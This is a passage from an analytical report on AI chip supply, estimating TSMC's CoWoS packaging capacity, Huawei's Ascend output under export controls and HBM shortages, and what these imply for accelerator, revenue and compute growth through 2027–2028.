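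Other capacity figures fit less well. The table repeats the calculation for different year-end capacity levels. The 2026 calculation assumes that revenue grows by 44% and that packaging contributes 11–13% of that year's revenue, in line with the "low-teens" percentage TSMC predicted in January.

| Assumed year-end capacity | Additional wafers that year | Packaging revenue per additional wafer |
|---|---|---|
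| 2025: 55,000 | 243,000 | $20,700 |
| 2025: 70,000 | 333,000 | $15,100 |
| 2025: 85,000 | 423,000 | $11,900 |
| 2026: 90,000 | 315,000 | $22,600–33,800 |
| 2026: 110,000 | 435,000 | $16,400–24,500 |
| 2026: 130,000 | 555,000 | $12,800–19,200 |

The test can only detect large errors. TSMC's other packaging processes may also have grown, and the shift to the more expensive CoWoS-L raised revenue without adding wafers. Both would push up the figures in the last column, so 55,000 for 2025 and 110,000 for 2026 remain possible. But 90,000 for 2026 would require revenue per additional wafer far above any plausible price.

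TSMC's statements about growth also agree with the estimates. In October 2024, the company said CoWoS capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025. The estimated average capacity for 2025 was 2.07 times the average for 2024.

Accelerator sales set a minimum for packaging capacity, because TSMC and its partners must have packaged every chip that designers sold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 562,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. If capacity grew evenly from 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024, it had to reach at least 56,000 a month by the end of 2025. Replacing Epoch AI's estimate of 377,000 wafers for Nvidia with Morgan Stanley's 425,000 raises that minimum to 64,000 a month.

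The sales evidence is therefore consistent with TSMC having capacity for only about 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. In that case, Chen and Shen's sources would have been right in August 2024, and the forecast of 70,000 would have been 17% too high. The 14% errors in the 2025 column are too small to show which forecaster did better.

The evidence is clearer for 2026. The accelerators that Nvidia sold between August and October entered packaging around July, on average. TSMC's capacity in July would have been 47% higher than a year earlier if it had been heading for 90,000 wafers a month by December, and 86% higher if it had been heading for 130,000. Nvidia's revenue grew by 103%. Higher prices and sales of other products explain part of that growth, but it fits the larger expansion much better.

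The forecasts of around 90,000 for 2026 were therefore almost certainly too low, though the error may have been closer to 20% than 30%.

### Targets for 2027 and 2028

Expectations for 2027 capacity rose quickly during 2026. In March, KGI (2026), a Taiwanese broker, raised its forecast for the end of 2027 from 155,000 to 170,000 wafers a month. Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026) reported a similar forecast in April. By July, equipment makers were talking about 200,000.

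| Date | Source | Wafers per month | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | KGI | 170,000 | End of 2027 |
| April 2026 | Morgan Stanley, via Wallstreetcn | 160,000–170,000 | 2027 |
| April 2026 | TechNews, via TrendForce | About 170,000 | 2027 |
| July 2026 | Equipment makers, via 东方财富网 | About 200,000 | 2027 |
| July 2026 | Optimistic market view, via 东方财富网 | 240,000–260,000 | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | TechNews, via AsiaAI.FYI | 260,000 | 2028 |

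The equipment makers regarded 200,000 as a low estimate, though they have good reason to be optimistic. Money DJ's October 2024 forecast, which also relied on what TSMC had told its suppliers about the machines it would need, was 12–14% too high for 2025 and 2026. An error of the same size would put capacity at the end of 2027 between 175,000 and 180,000.

The brokers' early forecasts for 2026, by contrast, were about 30% too low. If a forecast of 170,000 were too low by the same proportion, the actual figure would be about 240,000. That figure is probably too high, because the earlier errors came from underestimating demand. KGI had already assumed in its forecast that TSMC would be unable to meet demand, and named land, trained staff, cleanrooms and construction as the limits. Another surge in orders would do little to remove those limits by the end of 2027.

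TSMC can still shift space between products. The broker KGI raised its forecast because it expected TSMC to switch part of a plant to CoWoS from its planned use, SoIC, a process that stacks chips directly on top of each other. This adds CoWoS capacity without a new building but leaves less for SoIC.

We can test the targets by comparing how much capacity TSMC would have to add each year with the roughly 60,000 wafers a month it added in 2026. To reach 200,000 by the end of 2027, it would have to add 70,000, modestly more than in 2026. Reaching 240,000 to 260,000 by then would take 110,000 to 130,000, about twice the 2026 increase. Reaching 260,000 by the end of 2028 would take an average of 65,000 a year.

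TSMC's forecast of more than 80% growth a year from 2022 to 2027, which TrendForce reported in May 2026, also fits 200,000 wafers a month better than 250,000. If TSMC had capacity for 10,000 wafers a month in 2022, reaching 200,000 in 2027 would mean growth of 82% a year. Reaching 250,000 would mean 90%, which TSMC would probably have described differently. However, TSMC may have raised its plans since May, and its 2022 capacity is uncertain.

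Construction timelines suggest that the higher target will be reached in 2028. TSMC began building its largest new packaging site in Chiayi, southern Taiwan, in May 2024. According to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, by mid-2026 one plant there was in mass production and another was preparing to start, and officials had announced two more. If those two take as long as the first, they will open around mid-2028.

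Supply-chain sources estimated in 2024 that the former panel factory in Tainan had room for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, although TSMC was unlikely to use all of it for CoWoS. An expansion of 70,000 wafers a month would fill about one and a half plants of that size, and an expansion of 120,000 would fill two and a half to three. TSMC might have enough space for the smaller expansion in 2027, but the larger one would probably depend on the plants that open in 2028.

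A reasonable central estimate for the end of 2027 is therefore about 200,000, with a plausible range of 170,000 to 220,000. A total of 260,000 is unlikely by then, but plausible for the end of 2028 if demand holds up.

Accelerator supply in 2027 depends as much on when the new capacity arrives as on the target. KGI expected most of it in the second half of the year, and estimated that the extra 15,000 wafers a month in its forecast would add only about 1% to TSMC's 2027 revenue. The table starts from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026.

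| Capacity at the end of 2027 | Growth during the year | Wafers processed in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | Even | 1.80 million |
| 200,000 | Even | 1.98 million |
| 200,000 | All in the second half | 1.77 million |
| 250,000 | Even | 2.28 million |

TSMC would process slightly more wafers in 2027 if its monthly capacity rose steadily to 170,000 by December than if it stayed flat through June and then rose to 200,000. The delay in allocating tool orders in the summer of 2026 makes late growth more likely. A forecaster could therefore predict the December 2027 rate correctly and still overestimate the year's wafer output by more than 10%.

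## China: blocked chips and domestic production plans

The gap between nominal capacity and usable supply is widest in China. American export controls and Chinese import restrictions have kept more than a million finished Nvidia accelerators out of Chinese data centres for months at a time. China's own chipmakers can make enough logic dies for several times as many accelerators as their memory supply allows.

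### Finished chips without a market

The H20 is a slowed-down Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. After the April 2025 licence rule, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20s. Epoch AI estimates that this was 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which is nearly two quarters of sales at the earlier rate of about 350,000 a quarter.

The H20s had used packaging capacity when it was scarcest. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished about three-quarters of them between February and April 2025. Most therefore entered packaging over the winter, when the four big American designers were using 98–99% of CoWoS capacity. At 28 per wafer, 650,000 H20s needed about 24,000 wafers, roughly a tenth of CoWoS capacity in the two quarters around the turn of the year. An H20 takes up as much of a CoWoS wafer as an H100, so TSMC could have packaged a similar number of H100s for other customers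 instead.

Nvidia recovered little of the loss in 2025. In the quarter that ended in July, it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of its $4.5 billion charge. The US government agreed that summer to license the H20 again, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it. It is unclear how many of the remaining H20s were sold. By 2026 the dispute had shifted to the more powerful H200.

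AMD did better with the MI308X, its own reduced chip for China. It wrote down $800 million of inventory in the second quarter of 2025, then reversed $360 million of that in the fourth after obtaining licences and selling some of the chips. Epoch AI dates their production to late 2024 and early 2025, so they reached users about nine months late. AMD forecast another $100 million of MI308 sales to China for the first quarter of 2026, which would have cleared only part of the remaining inventory.

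The H200 was a standard product that customers outside China could also buy. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) carried a Reuters report that Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, including about 100,000 modules that combine a Hopper GPU with a Grace processor. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million for 2026, and Nvidia was asking TSMC about making more. At Epoch AI's estimated cost of $3,480 each, the 700,000 chips made up more than a quarter of the value of finished goods in Nvidia's January 2026 accounts.

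Making these H200s strained the supply of memory more than packaging. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished nearly two-thirds of them in the second half of 2025, when CoWoS-S had spare capacity but HBM was running short. They hold about 99 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for nearly 500,000 B200s. The H200s count as 2025 production but not as computing power available to users that year. When Nvidia sells such stock later, its sales rise without any increase in manufacturing capacity.

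### The H200s in 2026

The US government eased its licensing policy in January 2026 and approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies. The Chinese government then became the main obstacle to sales. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s to train AI models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should run the models on Chinese chips.

Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that the first deliveries came in August, but that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a November Reuters story, put the number stored there at about 600,000. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

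Nvidia had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China by 17 November, when its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October and had no plans for more. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is just under 100,000 chips.

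It isn't clear whether the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong came from the stock Nvidia held a year earlier. If they did, most of that stock was still idle after almost a year. Either way, an accelerator can be made, licensed for export and shipped most of the way to its buyer without adding any usable computing power. Shipped output is normally the safest measure of supply, but for China it can far overstate it.

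Beijing's restrictions on these chips probably left slightly more memory for accelerators sold elsewhere. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) warned that Chinese orders would compete with existing customers for scarce supply. Filling the orders for 1.3 million chips that Nvidia's stock couldn't cover would have taken about 183 million gigabytes of HBM, or 4% of the year's demand, based on Chiam and colleagues' figures.

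Demand in China remained strong despite the restrictions. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. Cards in this line use graphics memory instead of HBM, so estimates based on HBM or CoWoS exclude them.

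### How many accelerators Huawei makes

Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips, is the largest Chinese maker of accelerators. Estimates of its 2025 output differ by a factor of four. The lowest came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department's head of export controls, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), gives a figure of 805,000 Ascend chips, up from 507,000 in 2024. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* says this was roughly double the 2025 level. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* gives the same numbers, so it is not a second estimate. Epoch AI's later work is the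 most detailed, and also cites a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's expected shipments.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM alone |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends |
| Huawei's expectation, via the Wall Street Journal | – | 1.5 million |
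| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Some of the differences come from what each source counts. Bloomberg's 2025 figure covers only the 910C, but Patel and colleagues' count for that model, 653,000, is still more than twice as high. Huawei's target of 1.6 million is for logic dies, not chips, and each 910C contains two, so the target is enough for at most 800,000 910Cs.

The Commerce Department's figure is probably too low for total output. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* puts Huawei's 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion. If Huawei had sold only 200,000 chips, it would have averaged $37,500 per chip, close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's far more powerful B300. At 800,000 chips, the average would be about $9,400. The number of chips could lie in between, because the revenue may include servers and other equipment. Kessler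 may also have meant only what Huawei could make with Chinese-made dies, while Patel and colleagues included dies from TSMC.

Patel and colleagues rejected the figure of 200,000, arguing that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could make more than a million Ascend dies with a small share of its capacity. Capacity is weaker evidence than sales. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is almost identical to theirs but doesn't independently confirm it, because both rely on the same estimate of China's memory stockpile.

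The 2026 estimate implies that Huawei raised its plans after Bloomberg's report. Epoch AI's mix of chips needs about 3 million dies, nearly twice the target Bloomberg reported. Dies left over from 2025 could cover some of the difference, but the new Ascend 950s alone need more than 2 million.

Other Chinese designers are expanding too. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that Cambricon, which also relies on SMIC, would need wafers and HBM that Huawei wants. Adding Cambricon's target to Huawei's would count some of the same scarce inputs twice.

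### Capacity at SMIC and CXMT

The table gives SemiAnalysis's estimates of year-end capacity in wafers per month, not company targets. The SMIC figures cover processes at 7 nanometres and below. The figures for CXMT, China's largest memory maker, cover the wafers it devotes to HBM.

| End of year | SMIC, advanced logic | CXMT, HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
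| 2027 | 80,000 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | – | 100,000 |

Patel and colleagues called the SMIC figures conservative, partly because Huawei was building its own factories. They estimated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022.

An advanced wafer from SMIC adds much less to chip supply than one from TSMC. Export controls keep SMIC from buying EUV lithography machines, so it uses older ones that expose the same layer several times, which slows production and raises costs. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's N3P, so a chip with the same number of transistors takes about twice the area.

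The extra area also lowers yield. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, only about 18% of the 910C's 665 mm² dies would work, and a wafer would provide enough working dies for about seven accelerators.

Huawei responded by shrinking the dies, giving up computing power per chip to get more chips from each wafer. The Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. At the same defect density, 35% of these dies would work, enough for about 24 accelerators per wafer.

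Production at SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months at TSMC. New SMIC lines that start running in May 2027 would therefore add nothing to that year's accelerator supply.

SMIC has enough advanced capacity for Huawei's current output. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At 24 per wafer, these would need about 3,700 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's average advanced capacity that year. Even if yields were half as high, logic capacity wouldn't limit output. Packaging doesn't appear to limit output either. China has decades of packaging experience, and DIGITIMES reported in 2025 that the packager SJ Semiconductor had received orders from Huawei.

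### Foreign dies and stockpiled memory

Much of Huawei's output in 2025 used dies made by TSMC rather than Chinese capacity. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Those dies were enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

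Huawei also relied on foreign memory. The US government announced its controls on HBM exports on 2 December 2024 but gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. Samsung supplied 7 million stacks that December, more than half of the 13 million that Chinese companies accumulated. Patel and colleagues calculated that the 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpiled stacks, each holding 16 gigabytes, for a total of about 166 million gigabytes. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used about 122 million gigabytes to make roughly 300,000 of its older 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, if, as Epoch AI also assumes, only 80% of packages worked. The remaining memory was enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

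The assumed packaging yield makes a large difference. At the 98% yield TSMC reports for its own packages, the remaining memory would have been enough for more than 500,000 Ascend 910Cs.

Smuggling added to China's HBM supply. Patel and colleagues say traders sent HBM to China attached to nonworking chips, from which buyers could remove it. They thought this route had closed by September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory left Huawei with enough foreign HBM for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, and for 80,000 of its newer chips. It infers the amounts smuggled from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative.

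### CXMT and chips without HBM

The stock of foreign HBM is due to run out in 2026, so Huawei needs Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated that CXMT and a much smaller maker, XMC, will supply enough for 240,000 Ascend chips.

The two forecasts are closer in chips than in memory because Huawei is getting more chips out of its memory by putting less in each one. A 910C has eight HBM stacks, while the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 that uses HBM, has four. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei will ship the 950DT with 96 gigabytes instead of the advertised 144.

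Epoch AI's estimate of CXMT's 2026 output is a quarter of what a full year at the December rate would produce, because capacity grows during the year and there is a five-month lag between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator. For TSMC's packaging in the same year, ignoring growth and lag overstates the number of accelerators by only 43%. The error is larger for CXMT because its HBM capacity is growing from almost nothing.

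With the same correction, and if CXMT's HBM capacity grows evenly between the year-end figures, accelerators finished in 2027 will use about 385,000 HBM wafers, roughly four times as many as in 2026. With unchanged yields and a slightly smaller share for Huawei, that would be enough for 800,000 to 1 million chips of the same type as the 240,000 above. Higher yields would raise that number, while a switch by Huawei to the 144-gigabyte version would lower it by a third.

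Total Ascend output may not rise as much, because the foreign HBM that supported another 510,000 chips in 2026 may largely disappear. Huawei's forecasts for 2027 are mainly about products, and launching a chip earlier doesn't increase the company's memory supply. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported that the training version of the next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters early, and that Huawei admitted it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand.

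Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend output will nearly double from 2025 to 2026, mostly because of a chip that probably doesn't use HBM. Patel and colleagues were right about Chinese HBM, but they wrongly predicted that Ascend output would fall in 2026 unless Huawei got more foreign HBM.

That chip, the 950PR, accounts for 750,000 units, or half, of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Huawei describes its memory as self-developed HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones, because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. The 950PR also has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth. Huawei sells it for processing the prompt, the first stage of answering a user's request, which needs a lot of calculation but relatively little bandwidth.

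Patel and colleagues had considered such memory unsuitable for the leading language models. They may still be right for many tasks, so 750,000 950PRs are worth less than the same number of chips with HBM. Their forecast also shows the weakness of treating a limiting input as fixed, since a designer that can't get enough of it can change the chip.

### Fast or slow catch-up

Futurum's *Escape Velocity* argues that China can catch up quickly in HBM. It describes the lag as "one cycle, not one decade", with CXMT shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026 and planning HBM4 for 2027. SemiAnalysis also estimates that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow twentyfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028.

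A lack of money is unlikely to hold CXMT back. SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM* reported that the company was about to list on Shanghai's STAR Market. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT had also stockpiled years' worth of tools before the 2024 controls and could still buy important HBM equipment from Japan. On this view, the 2026 shortage exists mostly because CXMT is still in the early stages of increasing production.

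A company that can make a generation of memory may not be able to make it in volume. HBM3E stacks for leading accelerators have eight or twelve layers. Epoch AI thinks CXMT was more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones, which would explain why the 950DT has 96 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI also puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the frontier rather than one.

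The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei is falling further behind. By its calculation, the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. It also cites Huawei's roadmap for 2026, which included a chip weaker than the company's best existing one. This fits with Huawei's choice of smaller dies to improve yields.

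Controls on chipmaking tools also slow China's domestic production. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that they make it more expensive for China to produce chips at the scale that leading AI models need. Patel and colleagues found large gaps in those controls, because Japan and the Netherlands often matched American rules months late or not at all. They also noted that in trade talks China had asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but not those on lithography machines, which suggests that Chinese officials, too, saw memory as the more urgent problem.

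Many of these writers have a position on policy. Patel and colleagues and the Council on Foreign Relations article both support export controls, and a shortage of Chinese chips is evidence that the controls work. But Huawei gains customers by appearing able to replace Nvidia. The price of H200 servers is more neutral evidence. It tripled in a year, which would be unlikely if Chinese chips were close to meeting demand.

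The two sides disagree mainly about what to compare the growth with. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia in 2026, but with less than 4% of the total computing power. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, the figure is about 0.5%. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's Chinese suppliers to shrink from 73 times to 11 times. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, because SMIC's process limits Huawei's logic dies. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's computing power would therefore rise only to about 1% of Nvidia's.

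Even with more smuggling or faster growth in Chinese HBM production, Huawei would still produce far less computing power than Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario, China's HBM wafer capacity grows eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030. Huawei's output in 2030 would then be 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

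Both readings can therefore be right about 2027. The number of Ascend chips with Chinese HBM could easily triple that year, and Huawei would still supply only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

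## What planned capacity implies for market growth

The number of accelerators, the money buyers spend on them and the computing power they provide can grow at very different rates, and a capacity figure doesn't directly give any of the three.

### Units, revenue and computing power

Two multiplications connect the growth rates:

Revenue growth = unit growth × price growth

Computing growth = unit growth × growth in performance per chip

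Each term is a multiple of its previous level, so 50% growth is written as 1.5. If the number of accelerators rises 50% and the average price rises 20%, revenue rises 80%, because 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator shipments, uses H100-equivalents as a common unit of computing power. An accelerator's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s.

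The total computing power of chips shipped can grow faster than the number of chips. According to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful (2 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 1.21).

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

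Peak computing speed is an imperfect measure of useful work. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running a model depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, and both improved faster than peak speed.

A company's total revenue can also grow at a different rate from its accelerator revenue. In Nvidia's 2025 fiscal year, data-centre revenue grew 143%, but revenue from computing products within that segment grew 163%, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Revenue from networking equipment, which makes up most of the rest, grew more slowly.

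### A worked case for 2027

Suppose TSMC's CoWoS capacity rises evenly from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 200,000 at the end of 2027. If accelerators are sold eight weeks after packaging, those sold in 2027 would use about 1.85 million wafers, up 69% from 1.09 million in 2026. This exceeds the 54% rise in year-end monthly capacity because machines that TSMC added during 2026 will run for all of 2027.

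Growth also depends on the timing of new machines. If capacity stays flat until July and then rises to the same 200,000, growth is 51% instead of 69%.

Some accelerator designs are getting larger. If the average accelerator needs 10% more packaging area than in 2026, a 69% increase in wafers yields 54% more accelerators (1.69 ÷ 1.1).

Past growth gives a rough idea of how much more powerful each chip will be. CoWoS output approximately doubled in 2025, and about 1.8 times as many wafers were available for 2026 sales as for 2025 sales. If computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, computing power per CoWoS wafer rose by roughly 20% in 2025 and 40% in 2026. An increase of 45% per chip in 2027 would raise computing power per wafer by 32%, which is within that range. Total computing power sold would then grow by a factor of 2.2.

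The table shows the same calculation with N3 wafers and HBM as the limiting inputs, assuming that an accelerator needs 10% more of each, performs 45% better and costs 15% more.

| Limiting input | Growth in supply for AI | Accelerators | Revenue | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 69% | +54% | +77% | 2.2 times |
| N3 wafers | 75% | +59% | +83% | 2.3 times |
| HBM | 40% | +27% | +46% | 1.8 times |

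The N3 row assumes that total N3 output grows 20% and that AI's share of it rises from just under 60% to 86%, as Chiam and colleagues forecast. Most of the growth in this row comes from other customers giving up wafers, which can't happen again on the same scale. Even if every remaining N3 wafer went to AI in 2028, AI supply would rise only 16% without new capacity. Growth in 2028 therefore depends much more on the new plants in Tainan and Arizona.

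The N3 row also overstates growth in logic supply for 2027, because many accelerators sold in 2026 used N5. If N5 supplied a third of the accelerator wafers in 2026 and stayed flat, total logic supply for accelerators would grow about 50% instead of 75%, and logic would run out before packaging.

The 40% growth in HBM is an assumption, not a forecast from the memory makers. In this example, memory makers would need to supply about 69% more gigabytes to keep up with CoWoS. Designers could ease a memory limit by choosing chips that compute more with the same memory. Rubin, for example, has 288 gigabytes, the same as the B300 it succeeds. If memory per accelerator didn't rise, 40% more HBM would support 40% more accelerators and twice the computing power.

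Memory is the most likely limit in 2027, so the number of accelerators will probably grow at close to the rate in the HBM row, not the faster rate planned for CoWoS capacity. Total computing power could still almost double.

### Nvidia's revenue forecast

Nvidia's revenue forecast is the most direct statement of how much supply a large buyer expects to receive. In August 2026 the company predicted revenue growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Analysts had expected 45% on average, according to iFeng's *英伟达CFO：存储采购成本大涨 供应是限制产能主要瓶颈* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said supply would remain a bottleneck through at least that year.

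Kress also said that revenue could double if supply were unlimited (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia Boosts Next Year’s Revenue Forecast As Board Rules Out Huang’s Return*). Growth of 70% would therefore meet about 85% of the demand Nvidia expected (1.7 ÷ 2), leaving a much smaller gap than memory buyers report for 2027. Inflated memory orders may explain some of the difference, though Nvidia may also have secured more than its share of supply.

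In November, Nvidia raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue growth to 75%, which Kress attributed to growing demand and additional supply. She repeated the forecast on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

The forecast is more ambitious than the five-point increase alone would make it, because the fiscal 2027 base had risen too. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October and expected $130 billion for the next. With the first two quarters, fiscal 2027 revenue would total about $424 billion. Growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $741 billion.

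To reach its longer-term forecast at a steady pace, Nvidia has to increase revenue by about 15% each quarter. Revenue rose 18% and 20% in the last two reported quarters, and the forecast for next quarter implies 12%. Next quarter also has an extra week, without which the required pace would be about 18%, so Nvidia can't reach the longer-term forecast if growth slows much.

The number of accelerators this revenue represents depends heavily on memory costs. The forecast rise in HBM4 prices would add about $5,600 to the cost of making one Rubin. For an accelerator that costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for a B300, Nvidia could respond to such an increase in two ways.

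| Nvidia's response | New price | Price increase | Gross margin | Unit growth implied by 75% revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add only the extra cost | $45,600 | 14% | 66% | 54% |
| Raise the price enough for a 72.5% margin | $56,700 | 42% | 72.5% | 23% |

The first response gives the same unit growth as the CoWoS-limited case, and the second gives slightly less than the HBM-limited case. Nvidia's revenue forecast is therefore compatible with either limit.

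Nvidia's margin forecast points towards the second response. According to 东方财富网's translation of the November earnings call, the company expects a gross margin of 72–73% in fiscal 2028, after a low of 71–72% in the January quarter. Shilov reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. But Nvidia's long-term contracts may have fixed memory prices well below the forecast level, which would let it protect its margin with a smaller price rise. Sales of networking equipment and processors also complicate the calculation, since Nvidia expects processor revenue to more than double.

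Nvidia's January-quarter forecast already shows higher costs. At the middle of the margin range, its cost of goods sold would rise about 27% from the October quarter, while revenue would rise only 12%. Some of the cost increase will come from the switch to Rubin, but with a gap this large, neither cost growth nor revenue growth is a reliable measure of growth in the number of chips.

### What TSMC and other designers expect

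TSMC's figures are a better guide to physical output than Nvidia's in one respect. Chip designers buy HBM from the memory makers, so higher HBM prices increase Nvidia's revenue but not TSMC's.

In January 2026, TSMC said AI accelerators had brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, or about $22 billion. It also raised its forecast for annual growth in this revenue from the mid-40s to the mid-to-high 50s percent. At 45% a year, the revenue would reach 6.4 times its 2024 level by 2029, while at 57% it would reach 9.5 times that level.

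Even the higher forecast, a 9.5-fold rise in accelerator revenue from 2024 to 2029, now looks low. In July, C.C. Wei said growth was stronger than the January forecast. If TSMC reaches 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2027, CoWoS output will have grown about 6.3 times between 2024 and 2027. If accelerator revenue grew in line with output over those years, its growth would have to slow to about 23% a year in 2028 and 2029 for revenue to be only 9.5 times higher in 2029. Average growth of 70% a year from 2024 to 2029 would still mean growth of about 50% in both 2028 and 2029.

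CoWoS output is an imperfect proxy for this revenue, because TSMC earns more from logic wafers than from packaging and uses some CoWoS capacity for server processors. But TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports that TSMC expected demand for AI accelerator wafers to rise 11-fold over four years. That is 82% a year, close to the more than 80% a year it forecast for CoWoS capacity.

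The 11-fold figure measures customer demand for wafers, so it could exceed what TSMC delivers. Computing power could still grow by much more than 11-fold. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year while the number of wafers grows 1.8-fold, each wafer provides nearly 40% more computing power than the year before.

Broadcom's growth has recently been even faster, but a single quarter is a poor basis for a forecast. If its TPU shipments kept rising 65% a quarter, they would be more than seven times higher after a year, far beyond any plausible increase in wafers. AMD told investors in November 2025 that it expected revenue from data-centre AI chips to grow by more than 80% a year over the next three to five years. Such growth is easier for AMD than for Nvidia because AMD is much smaller. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 130,000 CoWoS wafers for AMD in 2026 is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for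 2025, but less than a tenth of the industry total in the same table.

Of the designers' forecasts, Nvidia's deserves the most weight because it describes supply the company expects to receive, whereas AMD's describes a long-term ambition.

### Two earlier forecasts of computing power

Two well-known forecasts converted chipmaking capacity into computing power before the 2026 shortage, so current sales offer a test of the method.

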